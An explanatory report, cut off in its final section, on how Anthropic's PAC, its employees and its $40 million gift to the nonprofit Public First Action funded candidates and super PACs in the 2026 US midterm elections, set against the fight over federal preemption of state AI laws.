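# AnthroPAC and AI industry money in the 2026 US midterm elections

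## What kinds of political money are there, and what were AI companies fighting over?

AnthroPAC is the political action committee of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. On April 3, 2026, Anthropic registered it with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects and publishes federal campaign finance reports. Anthropic's employees fund the committee, which gave about $200,000 to members of Congress and candidates in the 2026 midterm elections, which ended with the November 3 general election.

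That was a small part of what the AI industry spent. Anthropic gave $40 million of its own money to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules. Leading the Future, the largest group of AI political committees, wants a single, light set of federal rules. Its main donors were Greg and Anna Brockman and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Greg Brockman is president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funded its own committees.

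Federal law sets low caps on contributions to candidates but no cap on what outsiders spend independently to help or hurt them. Two court decisions in 2010 widened that gap. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court let companies and unions spend without limit on elections. It had concluded that independent spending could not corrupt, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*. A later case, *SpeechNow v. FEC*, together with action by the FEC, led to committees that collect unlimited sums for such spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

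This spending is legally called an independent expenditure. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* defines it as spending on a message that openly urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate, made without coordinating with the candidate, a party or their agents.

### The three vehicles

A corporate PAC, legally a "separate segregated fund," is a committee that a company sets up and runs but whose political contributions it may not fund. According to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF*, a company may not put its general funds into the PAC or use bonuses or extra pay to reimburse employees who contribute. It may not ask the public to contribute, only a "restricted class" of its stockholders, its executive and administrative staff, and their families. Federal regulations in the eCFR let a company address the same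 people on any subject. The company can, however, pay the PAC's overhead, so nearly all of what employees give can go to politicians. The FEC's *Fundraising for a separate segregated fund (SSF)* puts no dollar limit on what a company spends to set up the fund, run it and ask for contributions, and the company does not report those costs to the FEC.

A super PAC, by contrast, may accept unlimited contributions from people, companies, unions and other PACs, according to the FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs*, but it may not give to candidates or parties or coordinate its advertisements with them. Federal contractors and foreign nationals may not give to either kind of committee. The ban on contractors matters here because the AI industry sells to the government.

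A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit whose legal purpose is to promote social welfare. The IRS, the federal tax agency, allows it to make lobbying its main activity, but not election work. Many in the field read that rule as limiting election work to just under half of the group's yearly spending, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Companies may give such a group any amount, and it does not have to name its donors publicly. Since 2020 it has not had to report their names to the IRS either, though it must keep them on file in case of an examination, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020).

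| | Corporate PAC | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may give | Individuals; the company may ask only its restricted class | Individuals, companies, unions, other PACs | Individuals, companies, other groups |
| How much | $5,000 per person per year | No limit | No limit |
| Names the public can see | Donors of more than $200 a year | Donors of more than $200 a year, including nonprofits that hide their own donors | Generally none |
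| What the money may do | Limited gifts to candidates, parties and other PACs; unlimited independent expenditures | Unlimited independent expenditures; no gifts to candidates or parties | Lobbying and public campaigns; some election work, including gifts to super PACs |

The large AI groups combine super PACs with nonprofits. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* lists Leading the Future as a super PAC with two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, and a link to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Build American AI. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs: Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans; Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; and Public First PAC, which works with both parties. Donors to Public First Action can stay anonymous, but Anthropic announced its first gift and was the only publicly known donor when Axios compiled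 its guide.

### Limits on what a corporate PAC may give

Under the FEC's *Contribution limits* for the 2025–26 elections, a person may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year. The PAC may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $5,000 once it has qualified as a "multicandidate" committee. Primaries, runoffs and general elections count separately, so a candidate who runs in both a primary and a general election can take up to $7,000 from a PAC that hasn't qualified and $10,000 from one that has.

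Multicandidate PACs have lower limits on gifts to parties, however. A new PAC may give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year, while a multicandidate PAC may give up to $15,000. The combined limit for a party's state and local committees in any one state falls from $10,000 to $5,000. Either type of PAC may also give up to $5,000 a year to another PAC, including leadership PACs, which members of Congress set up to support other candidates.

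A corporate PAC becomes a multicandidate committee once it meets three conditions in the FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)*. It must have been on the FEC's register for at least six months, have received contributions from more than 50 people, and have given to at least five federal candidates. The five gifts can be of any size. The six months are harder to hurry: a committee that registered on April 3, 2026, as AnthroPAC did, could not qualify on its own before October 3, a month before the general election. (A PAC that is affiliated with an already qualified one shares its status.)

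On June 30, 2026, in the middle of the campaign, the Supreme Court ended the caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). A party can now plan an advertising campaign with its candidate and pay for all of it. The law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the decision did not change the contribution limits for corporate PACs, so a company's PAC can still add only a few thousand dollars to the party's larger effort.

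### From donor to voter

Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives its PAC $5,000 in June 2026. She can't give it any more until January. Because her gift is above $200, the disclosure rule in the eCFR requires the PAC to identify her in its report to the FEC. The PAC's managers then decide who gets the money. If the PAC is too new to be a multicandidate committee, they might send $3,500 to a House candidate for the general election and the remaining $1,500 to someone else. The candidate's campaign can spend its share on staff, travel, polling or an advertisement, and voters see the candidate's own message. Anyone can use the filings to trace the money from the engineer to the PAC to the campaign.

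If the company wants to put $5 million of its own money into the same race, it can't use its PAC, because it may not contribute to it. To raise that amount from staff in one year, the PAC would need 1,000 people to give the maximum. It could then give the candidate no more than $5,000 for each election, though it could spend the rest on independent expenditures.

A super PAC can take the whole sum in one payment. It hires its own consultants, buys television time in the district and urges voters to elect the candidate or reject her opponent. The candidate doesn't receive the money and has no say in the script. The super PAC's filings list the company, but a voter who sees the advertisement may not think to check them, and the super PAC's name may not show who paid.

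The company could also give the $5 million to a 501(c)(4). If the nonprofit had no other money and kept to the usual reading of the tax rule, it could spend a little under $2.5 million on elections and the rest on lobbying or issue campaigns. If it gave the election share to a super PAC, the super PAC would report the nonprofit as the donor and would not name the company. The Congressional Research Service also notes that super PACs report their donors, but the original source of the money is not always disclosed.

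The FEC could not enforce the rules behind these filings in 2026. It needs four members to do so, and it lost its fourth on April 30, 2025. By October 2025 it had two, and it still had only two in the month before the vote, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Forecasters expected the election cycle to be the most expensive on record. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that without a quorum the agency would still collect and publish reports but could not act against anyone who ignored the reporting requirements. Complaints have piled up since. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quoted a New York Times count of 19 months without a meeting on possible violations, the longest such gap in half a century.

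### The dispute over state AI laws

The companies and investors behind this money disagreed mainly about who should regulate AI. Congress had debated many bills but passed no broad law, and the states had moved ahead with their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that has opposed some of the state bills, counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One of the best known state measures is New York's RAISE Act. It requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

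Part of the industry wanted Congress to override such laws, which is called preemption. Where Congress has the power to legislate, a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, to an extent that depends on its wording. A draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A weaker form, "floor" preemption, sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. By November 2026, Trahan had moved the pair's later bill to that model.

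Supporters of preemption argue that without it, a company whose product reaches every state would have to follow up to 50 sets of rules, which would cause confusion, slow development and give China an edge. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) found this argument behind most of the industry's election spending. The trade group's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he expects to follow, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

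Supporters of state laws answer that states can act faster than a gridlocked Congress and can fit the rules to local needs, according to The Texas Tribune. Others would accept a national standard if it imposed real obligations. Anthropic took this position when it announced its first gift to Public First Action, saying the group opposes efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards." The group's stated priorities include keeping states' authority over AI, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing.

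Both camps could say they wanted federal rules, but they disagreed about what those rules would contain and what would happen to state laws in the meantime. While Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force and states can pass more of them. Supporters of preemption therefore needed Congress to act, while defenders of state laws could accept a stalemate, at least for a time.

Candidates did not always fit these positions. In Texas, the Public First network spent money on Colin Allred, a Democrat who wanted a federal framework that left state rules in place. It also backed Alex Mealer, a Republican who called for uniform national rules and praised President Trump's AI framework, which urges Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens."

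### What was up for election

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. On November 3, 2026, voters elected all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 senators. The House and Senate together would decide on preemption. Voters also elected governors in 36 states and members of most state legislatures, who sign and write the state AI laws at issue. The FEC's contribution limits apply only to the federal races, while state law governs money in the state races.

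Republicans held both chambers of Congress going into the election. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law would almost certainly need support from both parties whoever won. That gave donors a reason to seek allies in each party. Much of the AI money went into the primaries, the elections from March onward in which each party picks its nominees. Democrats won in November and are set to control the House and the Senate from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

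## What is AnthroPAC, and whom did it pay?

AnthroPAC is a corporate PAC like those Google, Microsoft and Amazon have run for years. Anthropic filed its statement of organization on April 3, 2026, and the FEC lists it as committee C00946111. Allison Rossi signed the form as treasurer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (The Hill, 2026) reported that the committee would give to both parties, with a bipartisan board overseeing it.

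The filing came five weeks after Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk." The company had refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump had told federal agencies to phase out its products. Anthropic sued in two courts and won an early order in California, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

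An Anthropic employee may give AnthroPAC up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), and the committee decides which candidates receive the money. Employees may also give a candidate up to $3,500 per election directly, and many at Anthropic gave this way too. In early coverage, the Washington Examiner wrongly reported that employees could donate "up to $5,000 per candidate" through the PAC for the 2026 elections.

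### Where the money came from

Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, has the fullest public account of the committee's finances in *AnthroPAC*, its page of FEC data. AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by October 14 and spent $321,669, which left $82,268 in the bank. It gave $198,250 to candidates and $123,500 to party committees and other PACs.

Those two sums add up to within $100 of the committee's total spending, so it paid almost nothing for staff, lawyers or fundraising. That fits the rule that a company may cover its PAC's overhead. The match also means that the candidate total probably includes no gifts from the last three weeks of the campaign, though Transformer dates it December 1. Reports on that period were due at the FEC by December 3.

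About 50 employees, including co-founders Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, gave the $5,000 maximum, which made up more than 60 percent of what AnthroPAC raised. Their names appear in Transformer's *Anthropic*, which lists individual gifts from the company's staff. Another two dozen people, including co-founder Jared Kaplan, had each made five payments of $416. Twelve such payments total $4,992, so these look like monthly payroll deductions set to reach the yearly cap.

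The $403,937 is about 1 percent of the $40 million that Anthropic gave Public First Action. It is a respectable sum for a committee's first six months. But AnthroPAC started with a lower limit on gifts to candidates than the PACs of older technology companies, which qualified for the higher limit long ago. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has no corporate PAC, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

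### Who got it

AnthroPAC gave $104,000 to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats, a split of 52 to 48 percent. The average gift was a little over $2,400 for both Republicans and Democrats. AnthroPAC also gave $15,000 to each of the four national committees that run the parties' House and Senate campaigns.

The rest of the committee money is split less evenly between the parties. AnthroPAC gave $5,000 each to five groups that support Democrats: the New Democrat Coalition Action Fund, Elect Democratic Women, and the political arms of the Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses. It gave that amount to only one comparable Republican group, the House Conservatives Fund. Another $33,500 went mostly to leadership PACs, several of which belong to Republicans, so the overall balance between the parties changes little.

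Every recipient appears to have been a sitting member of Congress. The only doubtful case is the "Mike Rogers" who got $2,500, who could be either an Alabama congressman or a Michigan Senate candidate of the same name and party.

Many of the 81 held posts with direct power over Anthropic's business. The table lists the senior members of ten committees in the 2025–26 Congress and how much each received, according to Transformer. A dash means the person is not on the list.

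| Committee | Republican chair | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Guthrie, $3,500 | Pallone, $2,500 |
| Senate Commerce | – | Cantwell, $3,500 |
| House Science | – | Lofgren, $2,000 |
| House Armed Services | Rogers, $2,500 (if the Alabama member) | Smith, $2,000 |
| Senate Armed Services | – | Reed, $3,500 |
| House Intelligence | Crawford, $1,000 | Himes, $2,000 |
| Senate Intelligence | Cotton, $2,500 | Warner, $2,500 |
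| House Foreign Affairs | Mast, $2,500 | Meeks, $2,500 |
| Senate Foreign Relations | Risch, $7,500 | – |
| Senate Appropriations | – | Murray, $3,500 |

AnthroPAC gave money to at least 13 members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which would handle most bills to override state AI laws. Members of the defense and intelligence committees, which oversee the Pentagon and the spy agencies, are just as prominent among the recipients. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon the whole time AnthroPAC was making donations. The foreign affairs committees also matter to an AI company because they help shape export controls on advanced chips.

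AnthroPAC also gave to party leaders. It gave $3,500 each to Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and to the three House Democrats who rank just below their party's leader: Katherine Clark, Pete Aguilar and Ted Lieu. House Republican whip Tom Emmer and his chief deputy, Guy Reschenthaler, each got the same amount. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate majority leader John Thune got nothing.

Agreement with Anthropic on AI policy doesn't explain AnthroPAC's choice of recipients very well. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the three-year preemption draft, received $3,500. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author who later moved toward letting stricter state laws stand, received nothing. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and has pushed hard for preemption, also received nothing. The donation to Obernolte makes more sense as a way to get a hearing from the House Republican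 most involved in writing AI law than as a reward for supporting state regulation, which would more likely have gone to Trahan.

AnthroPAC gave little of its money to candidates in close races. More than a quarter of what it gave to candidates, $55,000, went to 18 senators whose terms run to January 2029 or 2031 and who weren't on the ballot in November 2026. Only seven of the House members it gave to had won by less than five percentage points in 2024: Democrats Derek Tran, Marcy Kaptur, Don Davis, Vicente Gonzalez and Gabe Vasquez, and Republicans Tom Barrett and Zach Nunn. Together they got $12,000. The 2024 margins are a rough guide, since several states redrew their districts before 2026. Tran, who had won by fewer than 700 votes, received $1,500. That was less than half of what Schumer got, though Schumer's seat isn't up for election until 2028.

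### Why so many checks for $3,500?

Twenty-five recipients got exactly $3,500. That was the most AnthroPAC could give a candidate for one election until it became a multicandidate committee, which has a higher limit. It could not have become one before October 3. AnthroPAC hadn't chosen any candidates by late May, according to Transformer, and its first listed gifts to other committees date from June 29. Nearly all of its giving was therefore subject to the $3,500 limit.

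The amounts are consistent with the cap having limited some gifts. Fifty-five members got between $1,000 and $2,500, 25 got exactly $3,500, and one got more. If the cap had made no difference, some gifts should have fallen between $3,500 and $5,000, but none did.

The legal limit doesn't fully explain the $3,500 payments. Twelve of the 25 were senators who next run in 2028 or 2030. They could have accepted one check for the primary and another for the general, but AnthroPAC gave each of them only $3,500. It also gave $3,500 each to several leadership PACs, which could have accepted $5,000. For three House members, Emmer, Bill Huizenga and Rob Wittman, the tracker links to two filings, but the total is still $3,500. The committee seems to have used the legal limit for one election as its own ceiling for each member.

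AnthroPAC was similarly cautious in its gifts to the parties. It sent all four $15,000 checks before October, while it could still have given each committee $44,300. It may have wanted to stay within the lower limit it would face once it qualified as a multicandidate committee, or it may have copied what established corporate PACs give.

James Risch, the Idaho Republican who chairs Senate Foreign Relations, is the exception. He received $7,500, which is three times the typical gift and $500 more than a new PAC could give a candidate over a primary and a general election together. A $2,500 check followed by a $5,000 check after October 3 would add up to that total and comply with the rules, but the tracker doesn't show the dates of gifts to candidates. The tracker also lists two $3,500 gifts to Fongress PAC, which together exceed the $5,000 that one PAC may give another in a year. Those gifts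 could still be within the rules if, for example, part of the money was for a candidate's campaign account.

### What does a check like this buy?

AnthroPAC's average gift to a candidate was about $2,450, which doesn't buy much campaigning. By the end of June, the two biggest AI political groups had put at least $44 million into races involving 40 candidates, or $1.1 million per candidate, according to a CNBC count reproduced in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A dollar given directly to a campaign may be worth more than a dollar of outside spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that a campaign can decide how to use direct donations and isn't exposed to an outside group's mistakes. That matters to a newcomer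 with staff to hire, but very little to Schumer.

The more plausible return is access, meaning a meeting with the member or with someone senior enough to affect a bill. The best test of this is a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, which asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. Everyone who would attend had donated to campaigns, but Kalla and Broockman randomly chose which offices were told this. Requests to 127 offices described the group as local constituents, and requests to the other 64 described it as local campaign donors.

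Among offices that heard about donors, 12.5 percent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent of those that heard only about constituents. Including meetings with other senior aides, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. Because the messages were assigned at random, the difference must be due to either the donor label or luck. Luck is a reasonable concern because only eight offices in the donor group and three in the constituent group offered the meetings counted in the first comparison.

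Anthropic also differs from CREDO's members, who were ordinary people the offices had little other reason to see. Anthropic makes one of the most widely used AI systems and was fighting the Pentagon in court, so most members of the armed services committees would probably have met its lobbyists without a contribution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House with Trump on September 29 for a meeting on AI, according to a photo caption in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026). A $2,500 check adds less access for Anthropic than it would for a stranger, but it can get the company's lobbyists into the fundraising events where members and their staff spend much of their time.

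Companies behave as though they are paying for access. *Money in Exile* (2016), by Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer, found that when members of Congress lost committee seats because their party had done badly in an election, business PACs with an interest in the committee's work gave them less. Those members had lost power over the donors' industries, but their opinions hadn't changed. Judging by its list of recipients, AnthroPAC also seems to give for access. If so, its giving should shift in 2027, when Democrats take over the committee chairs.

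It is harder to show whether access turns into policy. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, looked for evidence in share prices. If contributions buy valuable favors, a company should be worth more when a candidate it supported wins. The study compared companies whose candidates barely won with companies whose candidates barely lost, because very close results are nearly random and the two groups should otherwise be alike. It also tracked changes in market estimates of the candidates' chances during campaigns. Neither method found a significant gain for the donors on average.

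That is good evidence against the idea that companies routinely buy profitable favors with PAC checks, but it is weaker evidence about AnthroPAC. An average can hide a few large payoffs. The first method also compares narrow winners with narrow losers, and AnthroPAC mostly avoided close races. If a company gains anything by giving to members who are certain to be in office next year, the gain won't show up in that comparison.

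*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. About three in four of the results showed either no significant effect or an effect opposite to the expected one. AnthroPAC's donors therefore probably paid for somewhat easier conversations with members. Those conversations could still be valuable on a subject as technical as AI, where few members hold firm views and staff often settle the details of a bill. Anthropic described a similar aim when it told Forlini that it wants serious candidates "in both parties" to understand the technology and the case for governing it well.

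### Was Anthropic's giving bipartisan?

AnthroPAC's own giving was bipartisan by any ordinary measure. When the PAC launched, a few of Trump's allies doubted that it would be, according to The Hill, because of Anthropic's past gifts to Democrats and its quarrel with the administration.

But the PAC accounts for a small share of the money that people at Anthropic gave, and their personal gifts to federal candidates were very different from the PAC's. Transformer lists $263,000 from Anthropic employees to Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for the House in Manhattan. Scott Wiener, who wrote a California AI safety law, got $202,199 for his House campaign. Bores and Wiener each received more from Anthropic employees than AnthroPAC gave to all 81 members of Congress combined. Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator running for the House, got $191,863. Smaller sums went to Mallory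 McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, who were running against each other for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, and to Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Colin Allred in Texas.

All seven are Democrats, and none appears among AnthroPAC's recipients. Their combined $780,000 is more than seven times what the PAC gave to Republicans. The comparison is flawed because Transformer tracks only a selected group of candidates and committees with a link to AI policy, so it would miss an engineer's gift to an ordinary Republican campaign. Some staff at Transformer's main donor, Coefficient Giving, also gave to Bores or Wiener. The amounts themselves, however, come from FEC filings.

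This giving was well under way before AnthroPAC existed. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, an average of over $12,500 per donor, according to Transformer. OpenAI's employees had given about $300,000. Transformer attributes the giving partly to pay, which is often in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and partly to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to give where they expect their money to do the most good. Many of them think advanced AI is among the most serious risks the world faces. A donor with that view would naturally prefer Bores, who had already passed an AI law, to a Republican committee chair.

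An Anthropic spokesperson said that employees give "as private citizens" and that how they take part in politics is up to them, which is fair as a matter of law. In practice, employees used their own money to try to get particular advocates of AI regulation elected to Congress, while the PAC maintained relations with sitting members.

The largest gifts to Republicans came from Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. According to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026), he gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Republican senators. That was more than AnthroPAC gave to candidates of both parties combined. Brown also gave $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee and appears to have given $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for local office in Texas. The Texas filing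 lists the donor's occupation as "engineer," so Shultz identified Brown from the name, middle initial, employer and city.

Brown had no history of giving to Republicans. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) lists Brown's earlier federal donations as $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Virginia Democrat in 2021 and $2,900 to an Oregon Democrat in 2022. Brown's wife, the investor Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, during the Pentagon dispute. Brown meanwhile became Anthropic's go-between with the White House. Shultz, who is openly scornful of all this, sees it as a rebranding timed to suit the company.

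The timing supports that reading but can't establish a motive, and at least one of the gifts has another possible explanation. Blackburn, a Republican, led the successful effort in 2025 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Anthropic has spent most of its political money on the same cause. Shultz found that other Anthropic executives and employees also gave to her, several of them in a single week in late June, when she was still in a contested primary. Brown's check arrived in September, after she had won the primary.

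Critics on the right have used a much larger figure to argue that Anthropic is a Democratic company. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* counts donations from investors and board members, so its total is weak evidence of Anthropic's own politics. These donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024, and Reed Hastings of Netflix, who gave more than $20 million to Democrats before joining Anthropic's board in May 2025. The more than $214,000 that Amodei gave to Democratic candidates and committees before the 2024 election is more relevant.

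In state politics, too, much of the known money from Anthropic's staff went to Democrats. Paviour reported in *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra in California primary's final weeks* that a dozen employees gave about $470,000 to Becerra, who was running for governor. In 2026, California let each person give a candidate for governor up to $39,200 per election. Twelve gifts of that size come to $470,400, so all or nearly all of the employees probably gave the maximum. Corporate PAC checks to members of Congress are all far smaller than that.

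Massachusetts is a smaller case, but it looks more like AnthroPAC's work in Washington. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that employees gave that money to candidates and political committees while lawmakers considered new AI safety rules. In August alone, they gave nearly $10,000 to House Speaker Ron Mariano and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House budget committee (NewBostonPost, *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000*, 2026). State law limits a person to $1,000 a year for each candidate, so at least nine or ten employees must have given to each man that month. Both are Democrats, but that means little in a legislature where Democrats hold more than four-fifths of the seats. They were also two of the people with the most say over whether an AI bill that Anthropic supported would reach a vote.

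## What did Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action pay for?

Anthropic could not put its own money into AnthroPAC, but it could give any amount to a nonprofit. It announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026, and its July 21 announcement brought the total to $40 million. Anthropic says the nonprofit may not use either gift to influence an election. Public First Action still sent more than $24 million to super PACs, which exist to influence elections, and many news reports treated those super PACs as Anthropic's. Both accounts can be accurate but incomplete, because the nonprofit had other donors and doesn't name them.

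### What Anthropic said it was paying for

In February, Anthropic argued that AI was advancing faster than the rules for it. It cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to political groups on the other side. It wanted politicians to support four policies. Developers of the most powerful models would publish more about how they manage risks, Congress would pass a strong federal framework before overriding any state laws, and the government would control exports of AI chips and write narrow rules against using AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

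By July, Anthropic was asking for much more. It now said transparency was not enough and pointed to its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic had released that model only to a limited group of cyber defenders. It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules and, eventually, slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also asked for tighter chip controls and action against "distillation," in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

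The February announcement mentioned no limit on how Public First Action could use the money, and reporters assumed it was for campaigns. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates." Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

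The condition became public in April, after Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions from government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections," according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. One practical reason for the condition may be that a gift limited to public education is less likely to violate the ban.

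In July, Anthropic described a broader restriction than it had in April, saying that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate "for federal, state, or local ..." The difference could matter because Reuters had named Marsha Blackburn as one of the candidates the group was backing, and a limit on federal elections alone would not have covered her race for governor. Neither description is the gift agreement itself, so the terms may have changed between April and July, or Anthropic may have described them more fully the second time.

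Even the broader wording allows advertisements that praise a politician without asking for a vote. Transformer cited a Public First Action campaign that told viewers "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged them to call him about AI safeguards. The tax rules do not necessarily count that as election work, though an ordinary viewer might well think it was meant to help Gottheimer. There is no public record of whose money paid for it.

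### How the network fits together

Former House members Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action. Carson also leads its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart leads its Republican one, Defending Our Values PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile of the network. The remaining super PAC, Public First, bought no advertisements and passed nearly all the money it collected to the other two.

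The figures in the table come from FEC data on three Transformer pages from 2026: *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*.

| Super PAC | Raised by September 30 | Of which from Public First Action | Independent expenditures by December 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $18.49 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $7.88 million |
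| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | $0 |

The nonprofit had therefore sent the super PACs about $24.3 million by the end of September. The three super PACs raised a combined $34 million, but that total counts $4.35 million twice, because the Public First super PAC passed that money on to the other two. Without the double counting, the nonprofit supplied about four of every five dollars the super PACs received. Its share could be slightly higher, because the listed donations to Jobs and Democracy add up to about $1 million less than the committee raised.

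The two active super PACs spent $26.4 million on 16 candidates, supporting 13 and opposing three. More than half, $15.03 million, went to support Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The next largest sum was $1.62 million for Valerie Foushee, a House Democrat from North Carolina. Support for Bores accounted for 81 percent of Jobs and Democracy's spending.

Defending Our Values spread its money more evenly. It spent the most, $1.49 million, on Carlos De La Cruz, a House candidate in Texas, and between $740,000 and $1 million on each of seven other candidates. One of the seven was Daniel Franzese, whom it opposed in Florida's 25th district while supporting Scott Singer. Excluding the Bores race, the Republican arm spent more than twice as much as the Democratic one. This fits the network's claim to work with both parties better than the overall totals do.

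### Who else gave to the nonprofit?

If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, all of the $24.3 million came from other donors, whom the group has not named. On June 30 it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, which included the Manhattan primary. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million by then (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). That leaves about $60 million from other sources. The $80 million total may include a few million dollars that donors gave directly to the super PACs.

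No public filing confirms the $80 million. The group had been vague about its fundraising before. In February, Carson told the New York Times that it had raised nearly $50 million. Transformer later asked the group's spokesperson whether Carson meant the nonprofit or the super PACs, but the spokesperson didn't answer.

Adding Anthropic's July gift to Public First Action's June figure gives about $100 million. A quarter of that had gone to super PACs by the end of September. The group also has a $15 million project aimed at conservatives, and Anthropic's money could pay for that kind of work if it didn't involve candidates. The public can't see how much of the rest the group has spent, or on what.

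Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this arrangement in April, when the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its leading AI policy issue, yet it was hiding who paid for its election work. Leading the Future's super PAC, by contrast, disclosed its donors, although it also funded a nonprofit that didn't. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard." He gave $500,000 directly to the Public First super PAC, so he appears in its filings.

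Cohen is right about the practice, and secrecy about an AI model's dangers could do far more harm than secrecy about a campaign donor. But Anthropic's claim that none of its money reached the super PACs would be much easier to check if the donors whose money did reach them were known.

### Can a restricted gift still help in elections?

Money is fungible, so a gift for one purpose can free other money for a different one.

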